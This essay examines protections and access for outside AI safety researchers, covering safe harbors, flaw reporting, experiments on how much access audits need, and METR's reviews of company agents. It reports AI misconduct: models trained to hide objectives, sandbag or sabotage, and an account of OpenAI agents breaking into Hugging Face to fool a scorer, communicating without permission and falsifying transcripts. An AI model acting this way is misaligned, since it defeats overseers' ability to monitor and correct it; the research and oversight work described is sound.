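Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules. The promise would cover research into any flaw, including any output that the usage policy forbids. The proposal's most important condition is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith. In a dispute, the researcher would have to justify their conduct in court.

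A company that makes such a promise gives up its own right to sue, but it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images, even for a test. The authors ask governments for clear guidance and, where appropriate, protection from prosecution. They point to a 2022 policy in which the US Justice Department said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

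The technical safe harbor would protect the researcher's account. It is a separate request because a company can keep its promise not to sue and still end a project by closing the account. It is also harder to design, because the company has to distinguish researchers from other people who break the same rules. The proposal includes two ways to do this.

One proposal is to let universities or nonprofits decide who gets a research account. Each organization would have its own API keys and would be responsible for any misuse of them. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. The paper notes that a company could still leave out its critics by working with only a few partners.

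The other is an appeals process. Researchers would register their plans in advance, including their affiliation, timeline and the forbidden topics they meant to test. If the company later flagged an account, it would look for a matching registration, then check whether the researcher belonged to a recognized institution, had kept to the plan and had followed the rules on disclosing flaws. A researcher who still lost the account could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in perhaps 30 days.

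The appeals process seems better for testing a company's own monitoring because researchers would not need special accounts. The test would still be fair if the company checked registrations only after flagging an account.

In return for these protections, researchers would have to:

- obey the law
- report flaws to the company and give it time to respond before they publish
- protect users' privacy
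- avoid harming users or disrupting the service
- follow stricter rules for the most dangerous exploits

### What if bad actors pose as researchers?

One objection to a safe harbor is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher, and a company that accepted such claims too readily might help someone build a weapon. The proposed safe harbor addresses this by following a practice from software security, where companies have long published rules for outside hackers and promised not to sue those who follow them. Protection depends on what people do rather than what they call themselves, so someone who breaks the rules by stealing data or selling an exploit can still be sued or prosecuted.

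In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo to Congress, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) go further and say that safety testing creates no additional risk. They argue that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway, and that without outside testing nobody else would know about them. Account bans probably do deter honest researchers more than criminals, who have less to lose and can use a false name.

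This reply works well for lawsuits, because a court can decide afterward, from the evidence, who deserved protection, and the delay does little harm. It is weaker for account bans. If a company leaves an account open while its owner extracts instructions for growing a pathogen, establishing bad faith later doesn't get the instructions back. The claim that testing adds no risk is too strong, at least for the most dangerous topics. Registration and review by a university would reduce the risk, but they would also exclude some capable people without an institution. Longpre and colleagues themselves say the trade-off needs more empirical study.

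### The Copyright Office's decision

Researchers also tried to change the law. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201, and security researchers had won one in an earlier round. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. The security company HackerOne, an industry group called the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics, some of whom had written the safe harbor paper, asked the office to extend the exemption to research on other harmful outputs.

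The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner backed an exemption, according to Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications, backed it too. Opponents included an app industry association and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared that a broad exemption would also cover disc players.

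The U.S. Copyright Office denied the petition in October 2024. Its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) calls the research socially important but concludes that the obstacles are the companies' terms of service and how they enforce them, not section 1201. Researchers would therefore face the same bans even with an exemption. In support, the office quoted the safe harbor paper's statement that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions. An official told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a judgment on the policy behind the research (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

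The reasoning helped researchers in one way. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, whose coauthor Harley Geiger had testified for the exemption, lists three common techniques that the office does not consider violations of section 1201:

- using jailbreak prompts
- opening a new account after a ban
- getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests

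A researcher who receives a legal threat over one of these acts can now cite an official document in reply. But the same acts can still break a company's terms, and the decision gives no protection from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Breaking encryption to study a model for reasons other than security probably still violates section 1201. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027, but if the office's analysis is right, it can't do much about account bans. To prevent bans, researchers need companies to change their policies or a legislature to require the change, for example through a statutory safe harbor.

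### What the companies changed

After reading an early draft of the paper, and before it was published, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and some academic safety research, though the scope was unclear according to the paper. Anthropic later began paying people who found new "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many requests, in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. Such bounties are useful, but the company decides which flaws to pay for, and this one doesn't pay for research on political bias or harmful advice to teenagers.

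These were the main improvements that Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, could report almost a year after the letter, and they found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection. This is a poor result, because many leading companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Several companies had told the researchers who wrote the 2024 memo that they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to. The 2025 brief therefore calls on legislators to require safe harbors if companies don't adopt them, and notes that the European Union already protects some independent research on social media platforms.

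OpenAI's contracts still contain the kind of ban that the letter objected to. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, refer customers to its Terms of Use and its Services Agreement. The *Europe Terms of Use* forbid users to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations," and the Services Agreement for business customers has nearly the same wording. Read literally, this wording prohibits every jailbreak, whatever its purpose, so a researcher who wants to try one needs a separate promise from OpenAI that covers the test.

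### Protection against copying

Developers also restrict access to stop competitors from copying their models, and some of these restrictions affect researchers. To estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer, a researcher may write a program that sends it thousands of prompts and saves the replies. Someone who wants to distill the model does much the same thing. OpenAI's European terms forbid users to extract output "automatically or programmatically," which on its face covers both. The Services Agreement is looser. It bans extracting data except as the service permits, which leaves room for normal use of the API. OpenAI's Business terms also forbid "model extraction or stealing attacks" and attempts to discover the underlying components of its systems. The ban on discovering components could easily cover a researcher who tries to work out how a safeguard operates.

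Some evidence suggests that researchers have also lost technical access. In early 2024 OpenAI's API showed scores for the five most likely next words or word fragments, and OpenAI's were the only closed models in the comparison that gave outsiders anything beyond the final answer. The academics who wrote to the Copyright Office said that companies sometimes withdrew such data, and complained that companies changed models without notice during studies.

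Without output probabilities, evaluators lose a way to measure very rare harmful answers. The Copyright Office's summary of the complaint doesn't include the companies' reasons for not providing them. Fear of copying is a plausible reason, because output probabilities can reveal some details of a closed model's design. So protection against copying has probably hindered researchers, but this evidence is from 2024 and doesn't establish how much.

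### Reporting flaws

Even a researcher who can test a model safely may not know whom to tell about a flaw. Many flaws are "transferable," meaning a jailbreak for one company's model often works on others. Telling only one developer leaves the rest exposed, but publishing before anyone has fixed the flaw lets criminals use it against all of them.

In March 2025, 34 authors from 24 organizations, including Google, Microsoft and HackerOne, proposed a system for handling such cases in the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarize the proposal's three main parts in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

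Researchers would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw, explains how to reproduce it and names the policy it violates. For harmful outputs, they should also report how often they occur. Knowing that a prompt produced harmful output in 30 of 1,000 tries is more useful to a developer than a screenshot of one alarming result.

Developers would set up a proper channel for these reports, with published rules and a promise not to take legal action against people who follow them. They would pay bounties for safety flaws as well as security flaws. Many companies offer only an email address, which gives a researcher no way to stay anonymous while answering the company's questions.

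A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who might need to act on it, such as other developers, companies that build apps on the model and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the delay and consider requests to extend it. This would take the decision away from the developer, who has an interest in a long delay, and from the researcher, who may want to publish quickly.

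The center could not make a developer fix anything. It also would not replace a technical safe harbor, because a developer could often find the researcher's account even from an anonymous report. A report has to include the time of the test and enough detail to repeat it, and the developer could match those details to its own logs.

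## Experiments on how much access an audit needs

Most of the researchers whom a safe harbor would protect can only send a closed model questions and read its answers. How much they can learn depends partly on how many questions they send. If a model fails with probability p on each query, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A tester who sees 1,000 refusals in a row can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. Drug safety specialists call this 3/n limit the "rule of 3" and use it to estimate the maximum risk of side effects that nobody in a trial had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

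To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 clean answers. A single failure raises the ceiling to about 4.7/n, and the tester then needs about 47,000 queries to support the same claim. Even that may not be reassuring enough, since a service that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. (A researcher with an ordinary account who asked for malware 30,000 times would probably lose the account first.)

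The calculation assumes that the queries are independent and resemble those the model will get in real use, that the tester recognizes failures, and that the model behaves the same in tests as outside them. A tester learns much less from 30,000 rewordings of one question than from 30,000 different questions.

Random sampling can also miss rare triggers. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, which appears in one real prompt in a million. A random sample of 30,000 real prompts has only about a 3% chance of including the phrase. The ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would be correct for ordinary users, but anyone who knew the phrase could make the model fail every time. And if a model behaves well because it can tell it is being tested, its clean answers are almost no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

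Sensible testers look for prompts that seem likely to cause failures instead of sampling at random, and can find a rare failure with far fewer queries. But if the search finds nothing, they can't use the formula, because they don't know how good their search was.

### The argument over black-box access

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google argued that some other method, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always be a better way to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google was partly right, because source code reveals little about what a trained model will do, but auditors also want the weights and activations.

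Besides the statistical objection, Casper and colleagues raise two others to black-box testing. The tester can't examine the model separately from the filters around it, and a developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

On the other side, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that testers can easily repeat black-box tests and that the results are certain to match how the system behaves in practice. The second claim holds only if the developer gives the auditor the same system that customers use and honestly reports its output. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more than black-box access. Sarah Cen, one of its two authors, took up that question with Salil Goyal and Daniel Ho in November 2026.

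### Measuring what each resource buys

Goyal and colleagues point out that the dispute over access ignores two other things an auditor needs: data, meaning the number of queries, and computing power. They measured all three together, in the following steps:

1. Choose something to find out about a target model, such as whether its reply is a lie, and a score for how well an auditor finds it out.
2. Build a "probe," a small neural network that plays the auditor. It takes in whatever the auditor may see and produces an estimate.
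3. Train the probe on cases with known answers, and score it on cases it hasn't seen.
4. Repeat this for every bundle r of the three resources, from few queries, a tiny probe and black-box access up to many queries, a large probe and full view of the model's activations.
5. For each bundle, try a range of probe designs and keep the best score, P(r).
6. Draw level curves, which connect bundles with the same P(r), much as contour lines on a map connect points of equal height.

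If a level curve connects a bundle with little access and many queries to one with more access and few queries, the auditor can substitute queries for access at the rate given by the curve. If the curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the audit. P(r) is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, because someone might invent a better probe.

The probe first had access only to the model's answer, then to the score or probabilities behind it, and then to the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output.

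### Fairness gaps and manipulated answers

Access hardly mattered for the fairness task. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers on synthetic data. The probe estimated each classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. A classifier that approved 60% of one group's loan applications and 45% of the other's would have a gap of 0.15. To get a wide range of gaps, the researchers rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalized others. They trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers and ran the final test on 253 others, with 4 to 100 queries per estimate.

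With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. We should expect this because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so a black-box auditor already sees the relevant information and mainly needs enough of it. With 50 yes-or-no answers for each group, a simple estimate of the gap still has a standard error of about 0.1 if about half the answers are yes.

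The benefit of computing power is harder to generalize, because the probe had to learn to subtract one average from the other, using as many as 5,450 input numbers, and an auditor could do that subtraction by hand. With that many inputs, the smallest probes had layers only one neuron wide.

Access was decisive in the second task, where the developer might be cheating. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more classifiers and asked the probe up to 1,400 questions about each. Half of the responses it saw were genuine. For the other half, the simulated developer had substituted the model's response to a similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

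They scored the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When the probe had only the yes-or-no answer, it scored about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the computing power available. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Together these raised the average to only about 0.7, but that average includes bundles with one query per classifier, where the probe did little better than chance. Going beyond about 100 queries per classifier helped little.

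The amount of access needed also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In another version of the experiment, the developer simply picked the most similar input with the opposite answer. These inputs were usually close calls for the model, so its raw scores were near zero and the probe could catch nearly all the substitutions from the scores alone. A real auditor doesn't know in advance how careful the developer is.

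The simulated developer always handed over genuine activations, but from the wrong input. A dishonest company might also forge the activations. Goyal and colleagues argue that convincingly faking activations across many layers is harder than changing a yes to a no, but an auditor would need a good probe and many samples to detect the forgery.

### Lies told by language models

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model received a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user, and the user then asked whether a statement was true. When told to deceive, for example, Llama said that Bishkek was a traditional Kyrgyz dish. The probe had access to the question and the reply, but not the instruction, and had to classify whether the reply was a lie. A reply counted as a lie only if the model was wrong about the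 statement when instructed to deceive and right about it otherwise.

The table gives average AUROC scores for the largest probe. A transcript is one question and its reply.

| Model | Text only, 3,000 transcripts | Text and probabilities, 3,000 | Plus one hidden layer, 100 | Plus one hidden layer, 3,000 | Plus all six layers tested, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
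| Gemma 27B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added another 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. If this pattern held for closed models, a developer could give auditors most of the benefit for this task by sharing one layer's activations, without handing over the weights.

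Whether more queries could replace access to activations depended on the model. For Qwen, 100 transcripts with activations from one hidden layer were far better than 3,000 transcripts alone. The two options were about equal for Gemma, and the 3,000 transcripts were better for Mistral. An auditor could therefore reasonably accept more transcripts in place of activations for Mistral, but not for Qwen.

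Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could use such exchange rates to negotiate, and that rules should specify the whole bundle of access, data and computing power for each kind of audit. This seems right in principle, but the exchange rate has to be measured first, and for a closed model that requires the access the company is refusing. A rate measured on another model could be badly wrong, as the difference between Mistral and Qwen shows.

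More access also sometimes made the results generalize worse. Goyal and colleagues tested the probes, without retraining them, on other kinds of lie. In one, the model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question from a user who had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it deliberately chose a wrong answer to such a question, and in a third it misdescribed its own character. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

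The probes did worst on the deliberately wrong answers, where those for Llama and Mistral did about as well as guessing. For this kind of lie, scores were highest when the probes used only text and probabilities, and fell when hidden layers were added. Across all the new kinds of lie, increasing the number of training transcripts from 100 to 3,000 lowered the average score of probes that used hidden layers by 0.015 to 0.028, although it helped in 4 of the 11 combinations of model and lie type.

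The probes had probably learned, in part, to detect that a model had been told to lie. Activations probably carry traces of that instruction, and a probe that relies on those traces will miss a model that lies without being told to. An auditor with more access could in theory ignore the misleading information, but would first have to identify it. A near-perfect score on one kind of lie is therefore poor evidence that an audit would catch another kind.

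### Searching for a hidden objective

The targets of the probes in these tasks were known in advance, but in 2025 Anthropic ran an experiment in which auditors investigated a model without knowing its objective. The researchers trained a version of Claude to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that grade answers during training. They taught it about a set of 52 invented biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to conceal its objective when questioned. Four teams audited the model, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, which draws on interviews with two of the researchers. The three teams that had the weights and samples of the training data all found the objective. The fourth had only API access and failed despite extensive efforts.

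This is probably the best-known result in favor of deeper access, but it comes from one game in which only one team failed. If one of the four teams was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. The successful teams had both weights and data, so the result doesn't show whether an auditor needs the weights, the data or both.

One technique that exposed the objective needed neither. The researchers had trained the model to hide the objective when it wrote as the assistant, but not when it wrote as the user. When made to write the user's next message, the model sometimes revealed it. Chat products don't normally let customers do this, so even an auditor who never sees the weights can benefit from a less restricted interface.

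*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that human auditing games are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't play again and auditors differ in skill. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to admit it. One behavior was to give only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its 10 final guesses was right.

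The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58% without access to the model's internals, by having a helper model write varied passages of raw text for the target to continue. White-box tools raised success from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models trained most strongly not to confess. One tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, so the investigator wasted effort on false leads.

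These results weaken the case for white-box access somewhat, but they depend on the investigator. Having a tool often didn't help, because the investigator didn't use it well. In two-thirds of the runs where Sheshadri and colleagues offered the raw-text method without the helper model, the investigator never tried it. A stronger auditor might do better with the same tools. The best black-box tools in their study also relied on features that chat customers don't have, so the results don't support limiting auditors to the public product.

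Auditors with deeper access can also fail when someone is trying to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities during tests, and another team had to work out which ones. After 160 hours with prompts and access to the activations, the auditors had classified one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three that were hiding nothing. When they could also retrain the models, they classified two correctly. Retraining on a single correct example restored the hidden abilities in every case, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so it may be more useful for measuring what a model can do than for proving that it was hiding something. The study had too few models, and only one team of auditors, to estimate how often such methods work.

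An audit based on a model's behavior did succeed when the models did not try to hide. Anthropic trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, and a researcher had two hours to pick them out from a group of five. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researcher classified all five correctly, using at most about 2,100 transcripts per model that an automated auditor had produced. The automated auditor alone identified only one saboteur, because averaging across transcripts obscured the incriminating ones.

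Two of the saboteurs committed flagrant sabotage in fewer than 1% of responses to ordinary customers' coding tasks, so a targeted search can find behavior that random sampling would often miss. But the auditor knew what Anthropic's internal work looks like, and Treutlein and colleagues say such models should be hard to tell apart without data from the setting where they misbehave. Black-box testing may therefore work much better when a company tells the auditor how it uses the model.

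### From small models to frontier companies

The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks each have only 865 parameters and take five numbers as input. They can show why an average needs many samples, or why a yes-or-no answer can't reveal a substitution, but the effects would probably differ in size in a frontier model. The four language models are much closer to commercial systems, but they date from 2024 and early 2025, and the experiment tested short replies to single questions. Frontier developers now run agents that work for hours and might include a lie in one line of a long report.

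The researchers also knew the right answers. Goyal and colleagues trained their probes on replies already labeled as honest or false, and they describe their framework as a tool for controlled research rather than for real audits. An auditor of a new model has no such labels for the behavior that matters most. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviors implanted in the auditing games may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident in training. The implanted behaviors may also be harder to find, because people trained the models to hide them.

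Goyal and colleagues' finding that computing power matters little in lie detection refers to the size of the probe. They needed only 2.4 hours of processor time to run the four models on the main set of transcripts. Testing a frontier agent on long tasks can be very expensive, so a company could not fairly cite their result to justify a small testing budget.

None of the experiments varied the auditor's access to the company itself, including the incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs that Brundage and colleagues say auditors should also receive. Goyal and colleagues say researchers could add documents and logs to their framework, but it would be hard to create a realistic company with known faults for auditors to find. Some facts may be hard to check even with good access. Brundage and colleagues expect that in less thorough audits, auditors will have to trust what the company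 says about how much computing power it used.

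## METR's review of four companies and its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

Goyal and colleagues' experiments did not cover documents, logs or staff, which an auditor can study only with a company's help. METR got such help twice in 2026. In February and March it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using inside their businesses, and that summer it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The companies took part voluntarily both times. METR published the terms, including some that weakened its position, so the two cases show unusually clearly what developers have been willing to accept.

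### The four-company pilot

METR wanted to know whether agents inside a developer could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Developers usually assess a model's risks shortly before releasing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead assesses how the companies used AI over one month, regardless of what they were about to release. This seems the better design for this kind of risk, because an agent can cause trouble inside a company long before any customer can use it.

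Each company let METR test its most capable internal model or models and read their raw reasoning text. It also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company's AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report covering all four companies, concluding that their agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

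METR did not need any company's approval to release its public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements that had required it. METR sent all four companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

Any company could leave the pilot unannounced at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, the public report would have looked the same as if only four had taken part. METR doesn't suggest that this happened. But its website also lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, and a reader can't tell whether that was separate work. Because companies could leave unannounced, it is hard to identify one that left over bad results or to clear one that didn't.

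The companies could also remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it describes as a subjective judgment. It says the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

METR says it accepted this because its work depends on good relationships with the companies, which affected both the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment." Leaving out claims it can't defend is ordinary good practice, but METR would presumably have been less careful to leave out flattering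 ones. A commenter on METR's summary wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability." This is consistent with *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier statement that METR had not meant to claim to have audited anything.

### What the pilot took on trust

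METR could check some of its evidence itself. To judge the agents' capabilities, it used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenge tasks, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It also drew on public reports and on the three weeks that one of its researchers spent testing Anthropic's monitoring.

METR had to rely more on the companies for other questions. Its case that people could usefully monitor the models' reasoning rested partly on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained that reasoning to look legible. An outsider would need to see the training process to check this. METR also relied on the companies for information about how they monitored their agents.

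To judge whether agents might attempt something harmful, METR documented 44 incidents from the companies' private reports, public reports and its own tests. We should treat that number as a minimum, since a company could have kept quiet about its worst incident. We also can't use it to determine which company had the best-behaved agents, because a company that looked harder and reported more honestly would have a longer list.

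### How the breach inquiry began

The attack on Hugging Face peaked from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the attack, and it said so publicly on July 21, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

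METR then published a proposal for investigating such incidents. It said companies should keep a systematic record of them, and independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst ones. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, though METR accepted that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

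On July 29 METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrower investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR conducted it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who worked as a contractor for METR. They published their findings on August 26. The table compares what METR had said a full investigation would need with what it got, as described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

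| What METR had asked for | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents in the attack, but not the research model behind the other 95% |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 by the end, with raw reasoning, covering a little over 90% of the relevant activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
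| Searches of the training data | Nothing, because the behavior's origins in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days at OpenAI's offices, in three visits |

OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't use the main model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This makes the refusal look less like an attempt to keep outsiders away. But METR still couldn't test how the model would behave in a similar situation. A company could have secured a dangerous model and still let a few people run it under supervision.

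### The seven questions

The agreement limited METR to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test that OpenAI was running contribute to their behavior?

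The first six questions resembled ones in METR's proposal, and OpenAI requested the seventh. The seventh was reasonable, since METR found that many of the test's tasks were impossible to complete as intended and that this pushed agents toward cheating. It was also convenient for OpenAI, because people outside the company had designed the test. METR could not examine the other part of the explanation, which was how OpenAI had trained agents that responded to impossible tasks by cheating.

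OpenAI also set the period METR could investigate, which Forlini gives as July 7 to July 13. METR's own report says June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts it saw were from July 7 or later. OpenAI has said that the agents had been communicating without permission since May and that they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but METR could not investigate either activity. It also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. It could not examine whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

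METR's inquiry shows that an outside team can correct and add to a company's account even on restrictive terms. According to early accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. METR found that about 700 agents took part, mostly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's report omits the agents' prompt, as Forlini notes, but METR describes the instructions in general terms and says they made clear what was off limits.

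### Checking the records

METR first planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company gave it about 80 transcripts that staff had selected, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and later added about 200 more. OpenAI also supplied the messages that agents had left for each other, but METR received the full set only late on the last day. METR said in its first draft that it couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because it didn't know how complete the records were.

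OpenAI invited METR back, and on the second visit METR tested whether the selection of transcripts it had been working from was complete. It picked 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. It found only three of the agents. OpenAI searched again and found six, then ran a larger check, which suggested that the transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

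OpenAI then put together a much larger set, using a simple search that METR could inspect. On its third visit METR picked another 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and thought it had identified the agents responsible for six more. The arithmetic that limits a model's failure rate works here too. One miss in 100 gives a 95% upper limit of about 4.7% on the share of messages from agents missing from the set, which fits METR's estimate that its agents accounted for well over 95% of the activity. (The share of activity it could actually read was lower, because parts of many transcripts were missing.)

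This is the most reassuring part of the inquiry, because METR measured how complete the evidence was instead of relying on OpenAI's assurance. But the check depends on the set of messages being complete, and METR got that set from OpenAI too. The agents had also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main set held at least 95% of the messages sent through the same system, which METR found plausible but didn't investigate carefully. OpenAI also attested that it had not redacted the transcripts and that METR was missing no critical steps between June 26 and July 6.

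The agents also created doubt by falsifying small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. METR found these changes obvious, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones that it had missed.

The team was also very small for the amount of evidence. To cover 1,300 transcripts in six days, each person would have had to read about 70 a day, and many were millions of words long. METR therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the team sometimes didn't notice for a while, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR says it can't rule out that they lied. It also says, probably rightly, that without them the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time OpenAI chose to allow.

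### Redactions and comments on drafts

METR could describe the general scope and terms of the inquiry without OpenAI's approval, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information before publication. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited METR to quoting 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. METR's private version had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. METR says that, apart from what it notes in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

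By METR's account, OpenAI had a right to redact the report but not to change or block its conclusions. But OpenAI commented on four drafts, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone partly in response. Some of these changes may have made the report more accurate, but readers can't tell because METR didn't publish the earlier drafts. Emphasis matters here because the report is 91 pages long and few people will finish it.

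METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 worth of free API credits. It says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this influenced its drafting and redaction decisions. A no-payment rule does not address this kind of pressure, but METR stands by its conclusions, as it did in the pilot.

The same kind of redaction right was also more powerful in the breach inquiry than in the pilot. For the pilot, METR could have written a fairly useful report on the four companies from public information and its own tests of public models. But nearly everything it knew about the agents' behavior in the breach came from OpenAI's private records, so OpenAI could in principle have removed most of the report. METR could still have warned readers that important material was missing, which gave OpenAI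 some reason not to remove that much.

The two inquiries also support different kinds of claim. In the pilot, METR could estimate a risk across much of the industry, but the estimate covered only one month and relied partly on the companies' own statements. At OpenAI, METR could reconstruct one event in detail and check much of the evidence, but it learned little about whether something similar would happen again. It wasn't allowed to investigate whether the new safeguards work, which someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next internal test would want to know.

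### The case for starting with cooperation

The strongest reason to accept such terms is that the alternative in 2026 was probably no inquiry at all. Goyal and colleagues note that California's reporting law did not cover the breach. They slightly overstate the case when they call METR's work the only external investigation, because OpenAI also brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face published its own account too. But without METR, the public would have had much less independent evidence about what the agents were thinking and why they joined in.

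OpenAI also gave METR more access as their cooperation went on. It had agreed to two days but ended up allowing six, and the number of transcripts rose from about 80 to about 1,300. After the first visit, METR offered to publish with the data it had, as long as it could describe the gaps. OpenAI initially chose that option because collecting more data would take time, but it supplied a nearly complete set after METR showed how much was missing. An evaluator with no right of access can still have some leverage if it is free to disclose the gaps in its data.

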